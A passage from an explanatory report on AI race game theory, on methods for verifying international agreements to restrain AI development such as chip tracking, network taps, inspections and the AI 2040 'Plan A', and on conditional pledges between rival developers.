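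Without an agreed date, a firm that stops first gets 3.24 from an ordinary rival and 0.74 from one that never stops, compared with 1.18 from an endless race. This is worthwhile only if p is at least 17.4%. So there are two trust thresholds, a lower one for stopping together and a higher one for stopping first, and they divide the possibilities into three zones:

- **Low trust** (p below 8.7%): every equilibrium is an endless race, and disaster is certain.
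- **Medium trust** (p between 8.7% and 17.4%): immediate joint stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
- **High trust** (p above 17.4%): endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, although two ordinary firms may still race forever if each keeps waiting for the other. If p is one half, the chance of that is at most 4.4%.

Faster detection lowers the threshold for stopping first, because an ordinary rival will respond sooner, but it raises the threshold for stopping together, because less is lost by waiting for confirmation.

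Suppose that p is 8.3%. Joint stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium as long as the mean lag is longer than about 2.3 time units. With a shorter lag, each firm prefers to wait for proof before stopping, and stopping first is worthwhile only if the lag is below about 0.56. If better monitoring shortens the lag to between 0.56 and 2.3, the only equilibrium left is an endless race, which makes disaster certain.

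In this example, faster detection can backfire only if p is between about 7% and 12%. But with the alternative numbers above, a discount rate of 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, the range is about 65% to 78%, and rivals could easily hold beliefs like that about each other. The problem comes from the option to wait, so an arrangement in which each side's stop took effect only if the other's did would avoid it.

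The model's results on delay and doubt apply only to two firms. The model also assumes that all risk comes from development, so a system that has already been built does no harm after its maker stops, although Fudenberg and Koh consider persistent risk in an appendix. The most important limit for an agreement is that a firm that has stopped can't restart, so no firm can break a promise, and monitoring only has to show that a rival has stopped.

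### A firm that breaks away in secret

In Fudenberg and Koh's paper on pacing, firms can restart, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, as discussed in the previous section. To measure this effect, they suppose that a firm sees a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, a fixed time L after building it. In this version, new capabilities bring neither profit nor danger until deployment. A firm that abandons restraint can then develop at full speed for a time L before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built.

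How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. With the numbers used earlier for pacing (α = 2, β = 1, safety research at half of full speed) and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives the following limits for a constant hazard:

| Hazard once capabilities outrun safety | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
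| 1 or more | Any |

A detection lag does not change the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is 1 or more, a firm paces because it fears the technology, so it does not need to be monitored. Detection speed matters only between the cutoffs, where the tolerable lag shrinks quickly as the firms become less afraid.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that a third party such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests advanced AI models, could place evaluators inside the companies. This would shorten the detection lag without requiring earlier deployment.

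### Two states and a shrinking window

Gan's model concerns states and starts from payoffs less favorable to restraint. Each state receives R = 2.5 from joint restraint, T = 3.2 from a secret advance that the other fails to answer, P = 1.0 from a joint race, and S = 0.6 from holding back while the other advances. Since T is larger than R, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states would cheat without monitoring.

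These payoffs come from a few assumptions. Each state values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at a further 4, and expects half of the control unless only one side advances. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Joint restraint, for example, gives each state 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

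Both states can agree to pay for monitoring, which uncovers a secret advance at some average rate per month. If the advance is found within the response window, the other state restarts its own program and the cheater ends up in a joint race worth 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is worth about 2.5, so cheating and complying are equally attractive when the chance of timely detection is about 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). Monitoring can therefore fail to catch most breaches in time and still deter a state that compares expected payoffs.

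With a window of w months, deterrence requires about 0.383/w findings per month, but the cost of monitoring limits the rate that states will accept. Each state gains 1.5 more from joint restraint than from a joint race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each unit of the monthly rate, so neither state will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Deterrence is therefore worth its cost only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056 months, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures, which Gan calls the critical window.

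The later in the pause a breach begins, the faster it must be detected. In Gan's main example, one state leads the other by six months, and both stop improving their systems while safety research continues. A follower that secretly carried on would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, 81% of its progress would come from ideas that spread from the leader, but there would be less to copy as the gap closed. Both states' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that began cheating later would start from the same position with more computing power and need less time to catch up.

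| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of restraint after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, and each side would see the same lead as on the first day. But neither would want to renew the agreement, because restraint would be worth less to each state than the joint race, which is worth 1.0.

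Cooperation lasts longer if the states also agree to match and verify each other's safety research, because the pause itself becomes safer. Gan illustrates this by reducing the probability of catastrophe under restraint from 10% to 6.8%. That raises the value of cooperating, shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the window to 3.45 months and extends cooperation to at least month 31.8. The model gives no result beyond that date, because the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

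The delay includes both detecting a breach and restarting work after the finding. If the leader needs one month to restart, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. A state that keeps its staff and facilities ready can therefore tolerate slower inspections, although that readiness could make its rival nervous.

### How much weight can the dates bear?

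The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes several inputs, including the follower's lag and catch-up time, from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The main example also favors cooperation by giving the leader a comfortable position. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither state would pay for at the baseline cost.

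If the two states are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement is possible only if a small lead doesn't decide the contest. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a cheater needs a 12-month lead, but it can't begin if six months is enough. People who disagree about how quickly a lead becomes decisive will therefore disagree about whether any affordable inspection regime could work.

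The main example depends on the debatable assumption that even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a state could use it before the race was over. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited out all 36 months would overtake the leader. But the leader would restart with far greater research capacity and still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, the breach would not be decisive.

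Deterrence also requires that the injured state would restart. In the baseline it would, because a joint race is worth 1.0 and continued waiting is worth 0.6. But these payoffs assume a much lower risk than the underlying scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, a leader that detected a breach would prefer to keep waiting, and monitoring could not deter a follower that knew this. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk enough to make the threat of restarting credible after 6.1 months. With the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

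This complicates the earlier point that a more dangerous race favors restraint in a stag hunt. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation keeps the agreement in place, but more danger also makes each side less willing to retaliate. Making the scenario's race less dangerous doesn't help either. At a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but restraint is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

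### Reassuring and deterring

Verification serves different purposes in these models. In *Racing to Ruin*, it reassures others that the observed firm has stopped. The firm wants them to know this, so it has every reason to let observers in and help them. In Gan's model, verification deters breaches, and observers must find something that a state is trying to hide. A method can work well for one purpose and badly for the other. For example, a tour of an idle data center is convincing evidence about that data center, but it reveals nothing about a second one that the host has not declared.

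Deterrence and reassurance also require different levels of confidence. A one in three chance of exposure deters Gan's cheater because of how that state values the possible outcomes, but it would hardly reassure the other side, since a state that did cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring that both states would pay for, a breach at the start of the pause would succeed about 51% of the time. A government that doubts whether its rival makes such calculations, or that fears a rival who would never stop, has reason to want much better odds of detection.

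An interstate agreement like Gan's needs deterrence first, then reassurance. Monitoring that does more than the minimum turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because secretly advancing against a compliant rival then leaves a state worse off than complying. But Gan notes that racing by both states remains an equilibrium even after they accept the monitoring. Each state still has to believe that the other will comply.

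The trust threshold is how sure a state must be that its rival will comply before it will comply itself. At 0.032 findings per month, the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating at the start of the pause, the threshold is 100%, because cheating and complying yield the same payoff against a compliant rival. Gan's payoffs imply a threshold of about 52% at 0.045 findings per month, and about 36% at 0.056, the most that the states will pay for. Monitoring above the minimum rate is therefore useful even though the minimum is already enough to deter cheating. It reduces both the reward for cheating and the harm to a state whose rival cheats, so each side can comply with less trust in the other.

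### Restraint is one thing to know, a rival's position another

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first issued as a technical report in 2013, shows that knowing how far ahead a rival is can make a race more dangerous. Transparency therefore needs care when it reveals a rival's progress rather than just whether the rival is keeping its promise.

In one model of an AI race, the team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and that team's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. A team can therefore beat a close rival by giving up a little safety, but a team with a long lead does not need to.

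Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and capability ranges from 0 to 2 while safety ranges from 0 to 1. The formulas then give a disaster risk of 0% if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. But if the teams mind losing only half as much and capability ranges from 0 to 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, with a risk of 67% rather than 78%.

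*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so that the state with the better program usually wins but not always. In the model, when capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut back drastically on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead nearly decides the race. In the paper's main illustration, this starts roughly at the point where a state could raise its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 65% by giving up a tenth of its safety.

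Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, gave the United States accurate public information that it was narrowly behind, and this started another race. The examples show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common, because the researchers chose the cases to fit the model.

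*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) weakly supports the same conclusion. Paired participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one, which paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The preregistered comparison found no difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The evidence for the effect of race position is weaker, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The risk in this game also fell on the player who took it, unlike a catastrophe that harms everyone.

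Together, these results favor monitoring that confirms restraint without ranking the parties. An inspector could report that a company has stayed below an agreed limit without revealing how good its best model is. But states or companies that want to deter a breach need some knowledge of their relative positions, because the time they have to respond depends on the gap between them and on their computing power. A state that misjudges either may set its inspectors a deadline that is too late.

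## What can inspectors and instruments verify about AI development?

Inspectors can learn much more about the chips a developer has than about what it does with them. Outsiders can photograph or count data centers, power lines and chips, but to check what a computation was for, they need records, instruments on site or people who were involved. This difficulty limits what rivals can usefully promise each other because, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues, states are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

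### Which promises leave traces?

Four promises come up often in proposals for joint restraint, and they differ greatly in what outsiders can see. "Compute" here means computing power.

| Promise | Visible from outside | Visible only from inside |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Large data centers, chip purchases, power use | What the chips computed, and whether several sites worked on one model |
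| A limit on using AI to speed up AI research | Almost nothing | Who gave the models their tasks, and why |
| A minimum share of compute for safety research | Rough estimates of all research compute | Which projects used the compute, and whether they were really about safety |
| No release of a new model | Products on sale | Use by the company's own staff or by a few selected customers |

The limit on training is the easiest to connect to something physical, because a frontier run needs thousands of chips for months. The limit on automated research is much harder to connect, because a model that writes code for a paying customer can also write code for its developer's next model, on the same chips with the same power draw.

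One way round this is to regulate a quantity that inspectors can measure. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. Outsiders can already roughly estimate this split, as the research group Epoch AI does for five large developers in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals like these, or the total compute used to train a model, are probably not enough. A fixed amount of research compute also produces more research as AI gets better at doing it.

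The share of compute that a company spends on safety is even harder to verify, because safety and capability research use the same chips and often the same experiments. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite press reports that it broke this promise. No one could have detected this with instruments outside the company. Gan finds that a pause lasts longer if states match and verify each other's safety research, but that research is among the hardest things to verify.

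### Finding the chips

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must check that declared computing follows the rules and that there is no large-scale undeclared computing elsewhere. The second job is mostly a search for chips.

AI chips are easier to track because their production is so concentrated. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could start with factory output, follow each batch through sales records to a buyer, and then count the chips at the buyer's data center. Any missing chips would need an explanation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes methods governments could put in place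 in about a year to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. The methods are meant for export controls, but verifying an agreement on restraint would require much of the same information.

Satellites and power data provide a separate check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that by 2025 the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city. Yet the study, which collected public data on more than 500 systems, estimated that it had captured only 10–20% of what existed. Governments have better sources than the public does, but the low coverage suggests that even large systems may go unnoticed.

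Finding a data center doesn't reveal what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of which the leading developers don't use. An agreement that covered only those developers' own sites would leave out most of the hardware that could train a large model.

Satellites and spies can show the general scale of another state's investment in compute and power, but they can't reliably show what it computes, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Verifying what a state's chips are doing requires that state's cooperation.

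### Checking what the chips did

An inspector in a data center can count chips, look at the cabling and check the seals on instruments. But a rack that is training a forbidden model looks the same as any other rack, so inspectors need evidence that connects the hardware to a particular computation.

Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential method in 2023 in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, including the data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later take snapshots from a sample of chips, ask the developer which run each one came from, and repeat short stretches of that run to check whether the records reproduced the snapshot. Supply-chain monitoring would make sure nobody had a large stock of chips outside the system.

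Inspectors could check a developer's records of what its chips did without repeating all the work. If 1% of the records are false, an inspector who re-runs 100 chosen at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and one who re-runs 300 has a 95% chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on the size of the data center. If only 0.1% are false, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance. For sampling to work, the developer must also commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose. It can do this by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone changed them.

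Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to tie such records to the hardware:

- **Functions built into chips.** The chip itself logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis. This gives the most complete view, and some of the security features it relies on are already common. But inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.
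- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Owners could add some versions to existing data centers.
- **Power meters and similar sensors.** These measurements give an estimate of how much computing a site did in total. Inspectors re-run samples of the declared work on a small trusted cluster, then check that all the declared work adds up to the total.

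Precision matters for the third method. If inspectors can account for only 95% of the computing at a site with 100,000 chips, 5,000 chips' worth of work could go unexplained. Baker and colleagues treat thousands of chips running for months as large-scale use, so a 5% error could hide use that the agreement was meant to cover.

None of the three is ready to be used to police an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until research and testing have advanced much further. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built devices in data centers and a jointly verified facility that could analyse confidential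 records without revealing them.

Progress since then is hard to measure from outside. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions about optical hardware and large-scale manufacturing, and recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that only runs existing models. Amodo, a company that works on such technology, calls in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* for a funded team of attackers to test the devices and publish its results, including the failures. Until someone does this, claims about how ready the devices are will rest mostly on engineering judgment.

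### What people can reveal

The people who run a project know what it is for, so they are the best source on promises that instruments can hardly check. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence to their three technical layers of verification. States could use these additional layers almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

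Several weak layers of verification can be strong in combination. If three layers each had a 30% chance of exposing a breach and worked independently, there would be a 66% chance that at least one exposed it. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, which seems right for a power meter and a whistleblower. That claim is less convincing for the three layers that depend on people, because a small and loyal team would weaken all of them at once.

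A government that learns of a breach through intelligence may also be unable to show others how it found out, so its finding can justify its own response without convincing anyone else. Whistleblowers who can speak to an international body avoid this problem. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protection among its methods and warns that companies' own reports are no substitute for outside oversight.

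Evaluators working inside AI companies can already examine models and ask about training, but within limits. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a staff member at the evaluation group METR, describes some of them. For its report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans can't read, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all stated that theirs did not, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could see everything. In the first exercise with an evaluator embedded in a company, one METR employee spent three weeks hiding any hint of the findings from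 a manager.

This access is valuable, but companies gave it voluntarily, so it is better suited to reassuring others than to detecting cheating.

No one has yet used any method in the next table to check compliance with an agreement to restrain AI, so the speeds are rough estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | Speed | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and sales records | Weeks for new chips, months for old ones | Moderate | Parts of it within about a year |
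| Satellite images and power data | Weeks to months | Low, and needs no consent | In use |
| On-site inspection | Days, once inspectors are admitted | High | Ready for counting chips, weak on computations |
| Re-running training records | Days to weeks | High, unless the analysis is confidential | Research stage |
| Chip functions, taps and sensors | Hours to days | High, unless the analysis is confidential | Some parts exist, but few tests against attackers |
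| Evaluators inside companies | Weeks to months | High | In use, on terms the companies accept |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Unpredictable | Moderate | Ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Unpredictable | High, and needs no consent | In use |

### A complete scheme: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that combines most of these methods. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040.

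The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the verification terms in *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would order designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they comply. They would then locate existing chips. Most are in huge data centers that would be hard to hide, and the governments could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, both countries would move their chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors would install monitoring devices and check for tampering.

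*A short summary of AI 2040* describes an initial, temporary halt to training new models worldwide, meant to give governments time to negotiate, while data centers continue to run existing models. The halt also makes inspection simpler, because inspectors only have to establish whether a site is training anything at all. That is easier than judging how large a training run is or whether its purpose is acceptable.

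Training later resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish what happens in their research data centers, including their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. The sites that serve customers stay private, as do the finished models' weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone would need to run a copy). The two countries share a limit on capabilities and raise it together. Each regulates its own companies, and everyone can see how.

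Publication offers a way to check promises that leave no physical trace. The METR essay argues that once outsiders agreed a practice was dangerous, they could look at whether a company was using it. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could point out violations as they happened. Rules could also be vaguer, because nobody would have to define every borderline case in advance.

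Kokotajlo estimates that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. If that is right, money is not the obstacle, although the estimate leaves out what companies would lose by publishing their research.

The timetable for the technology is more doubtful. Alexander says the monitoring devices could be ready in one to two years, and mentions having recommended grants to organisations building them. Harack and colleagues allowed five years for a verifiable regime. The estimates may differ partly because Plan A starts with a simple stopgap, while Harack and colleagues assumed the rules would have to cover sensitive military and intelligence work without exposing it. The AI Futures Project accepts that its plan would be slower, riskier and more expensive if the technology came late, but still prefers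 it to the alternatives.

Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that large data centers and chip plants may be easy to observe, but that this does not make two governments willing to accept the deal. He also criticizes the proposal to put each country's new data centers where its rival could seize them if the deal failed. He argues that in a false alarm, each side could feel pressure to strike first to avoid losing its data centers.

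### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic also described how hard a slowdown or pause would be to verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The inputs to training runs have many other uses, and whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. Anthropic added that older verification regimes took decades to build, and that there is not that much time.

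According to Plan A, a hidden project would be too small to matter for a long time. Accounting for 98.5% of 20 million H100 equivalents would still leave 300,000 missing, about as many as in three of the largest clusters of early 2025, though no single owner would have them all. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated that even a state that had skilfully diverted chips before the deal would have only about one-thirtieth of a leading developer's pre-deal compute. The team member also estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade by then.

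On these figures, the main danger is an open breakdown, which inspectors cannot prevent. But the figures come from the plan's own modelling, and the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* lists questions about the plan's feasibility that still need work.

A small hidden stock of chips would also change the results of Gan's model. In that model, a cheating follower uses all of its growing compute, and cooperation ends well before Plan A's five-year pause would. A cheater limited to undeclared chips should take longer to catch up, giving its rival more time to respond. Plan A therefore depends much more on a nearly complete chip count than a short pause would.

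Better algorithms make that count less useful. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a hidden 1.5% of the stock could do after about six years what the entire stock could do at the start, provided the hidden project had the new methods. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would become looser at the same rate, so the parties would have to keep lowering it. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals for a world with rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites, so inspectors must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Alexander concedes that once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal between parties that don't trust each other becomes impossible. He expects this to take a few decades.

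Some readers of *AI 2040* think it could happen much sooner. One commenter on the announcement argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the spread of such ideas instead of requiring publication. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, so capping compute also slows the search for better methods. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules, but worried that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

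A further comment concerned a scenario in which American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept an extremely efficient method secret from everyone else. Both governments could then use the method in secret, and neither could verify that the other was refraining. The deal would hold only if each government feared the technology enough to refrain without knowing what the other was doing, in which case assurance would not be what sustained it.

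### Research hidden in ordinary use

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. They argue that agreements have worked best for technologies like that. But this description fits a secret military program better than the present industry, in which the same companies sell AI to the public and use it to build their next models. If the dangerous step is automated research, companies would do it with the same equipment they use for everything else.

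Plan A deals with this partly by publishing research and partly by monitoring how people use the most capable models. According to the comment that gave the 10% estimate, a covert project would find it very hard to use legally deployed expert-level AIs for its research without being detected. But the plan also includes a promise to keep customers' data private. It can do both only if automated monitors can recognise AI research without showing a rival what customers are doing. The monitors would also need a definition of AI research, which negotiators would have to agree on because no instrument can settle it. That definition would probably have to exclude a lot of ordinary software work.

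### The price of being inspected

Inspection can reveal things that a state or company has good reason to protect, including model weights, customer data and military uses of AI. Algorithmic ideas are especially exposed, because an inspector could remember a good one after leaving. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

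Technical safeguards aim to limit what the inspector learns. An analysis device can restrict its report to whether a declared computation followed the rules, and keep the data inside a facility that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to large-scale computing, to exempt smaller users. They would require several parties to approve any enforcement carried out through the same devices. They warn that verification without such limits could centralise information and power.

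Plan A would publish most research secrets. This would remove the conflict for algorithms, but according to the METR essay, companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The essay predicts that the world will probably settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Publication would also give a covert project access to everyone else's methods, which is one reason the plan keeps the weights secret. Under the scenario's default assumptions, an AI that outperforms top experts is only two months away from superintelligence, so a stolen or published copy of its weights could be enough for a covert project to get there.

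### How good does verification have to be?

Katzke and Futerman hold that verification can be far from perfect when racing is very dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this idea broader support. They list five ways a race could end in catastrophe, including loss of control, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a war to stop it. They note that the five rest on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses one still has to worry about the others. If five independent dangers each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 41%. A state that believes this has little reason to cheat, and it knows the same is true of an equally worried rival. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, so states still need some evidence about their opponents.

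How much evidence a state needs from inspections depends on how much it already trusts its rival. Suppose a state thinks its rival will comply with probability p, and that inspectors would detect a breach with probability d. If they find nothing, the probability of compliance rises to p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)). The table shows the d needed to raise this probability to a given trust threshold.

| Trust before inspection | Detection needed for a threshold of 2/3 | Detection needed for a threshold of 90% |
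|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 89% |
| 80% | None | 56% |

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States has 80% trust in China and needs more than 90%. Inspections that found nothing would raise trust to the 90% threshold if they had a 56% chance of catching a secret project, which is far from perfect detection. A government that started with 50% trust would need inspections with an 89% chance of catching one, which is demanding for methods that nobody has yet tested against a determined opponent.

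Good inspections may also make the rival less likely to cheat, so the table somewhat overstates what they must achieve. But false alarms make the inspectors' task harder. If they monitored 500 sites and each had a 1% chance per month of producing a suspicious reading by accident, they would have to explain five innocent cases a month on average. A government that already distrusted its rival could take any of these as proof of cheating, and one that badly wanted the deal to survive could dismiss a real breach as another false alarm.

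## How do conditional pledges work, and what makes them credible?

In a stag hunt, nobody wants to be the first to stop, and inspectors can check a promise only after someone has made it. A conditional pledge commits a party to restraint only if a later event occurs, and its value depends largely on the event chosen.

### Two kinds of "if"

An if-then commitment, common in AI companies' safety policies, is a promise to take a stated precaution, such as pausing, if a model reaches a stated capability. A reciprocal pledge is a promise to hold back if named others do the same. Only the reciprocal pledge protects a company from being the only one to stop.

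In the stag hunt from the first section, R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 1. Suppose two companies are racing and get 5 each (P). One has promised to pause if it develops a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and it then develops one. If it keeps its promise and the rival keeps racing, its payoff falls to 1 (S) and the rival's rises to 8 (T).

If a company pledges to stop when its model reaches a certain capability, a rival's identical pledge may not help it much, because the rival will stop only when its own model reaches that capability. A rival that is six months behind can spend those six months catching up. A company that foresees this has a motive to set its threshold high, or to read a borderline test result leniently.

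With a reciprocal pledge, the company would stop only if the rival stopped too. If the rival refuses, both carry on, however dangerous their models become. A pledge can combine the two conditions, so that a dangerous capability triggers a pause by everyone.

### A pledge that binds nobody until enough have signed

A reciprocal pledge can be written as a threshold pledge, also called an assurance contract. Each party signs a promise to cooperate, and the promise takes effect only when enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding campaigns work the same way when they return everyone's money if they miss their goal. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements that players sign before a prisoner's dilemma, includes such a refund in its model of a shared project. Nobody can refund months of lost research, so developers would need to know that the threshold had been reached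 before any of them stopped work.

Suppose that the two companies will race unless they agree otherwise, and that a pledge takes effect only if both sign. If signatories keep their word, the payoffs are:

| Own choice | The other signs | The other does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 10 | 5 |
| Do not sign | 5 | 5 |

If the other company doesn't sign, the pledge lapses and both companies race for a payoff of 5, as they would have done anyway. If the other company does sign, signing raises a company's payoff from 5 to 10. A company therefore loses nothing by signing, and it gains on average if there is any chance that the other will sign. At a 10% chance, signing is worth 5.5 on average and not signing is worth 5. Without a pledge, stopping in the hope that the other company will stop is worth only 1.9 on average at the same odds, compared with 5.3 for racing. The trust threshold is 2/3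 for stopping without a pledge and zero for signing one.

This table would be the same if T were 12, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ if the companies can cheat after signing. With T at 8, a signatory that cheats on a compliant partner loses 2. With T at 12, it gains 2, so both companies sign, both cheat, and each gets 5. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* contains a similar result for two countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts. If both can break their promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and emissions don't change.

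A penalty can make the pledge credible if its expected value exceeds the 2 that a cheat gains. The penalty has to exceed 4 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 20 if they catch one in ten.

A conditional pledge removes the risk that nobody else joins, but a partner may still sign in bad faith, even in a stag hunt. Aumann's objection to promises applies here too, because a company that intends to race still gains if its partner stops. A signatory must still be two-thirds sure that its partner will comply.

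### Conditional offers in the laboratory

Economists have tested offers of this kind in games where each player gains by contributing nothing. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, put 195 people into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every member received 10 points and either kept them or put them into a joint project. Each contribution paid 6 points to every member, so a contributor lost 4 points while the group gained 20. Each member got 30 points if everyone contributed and 10 if nobody did.

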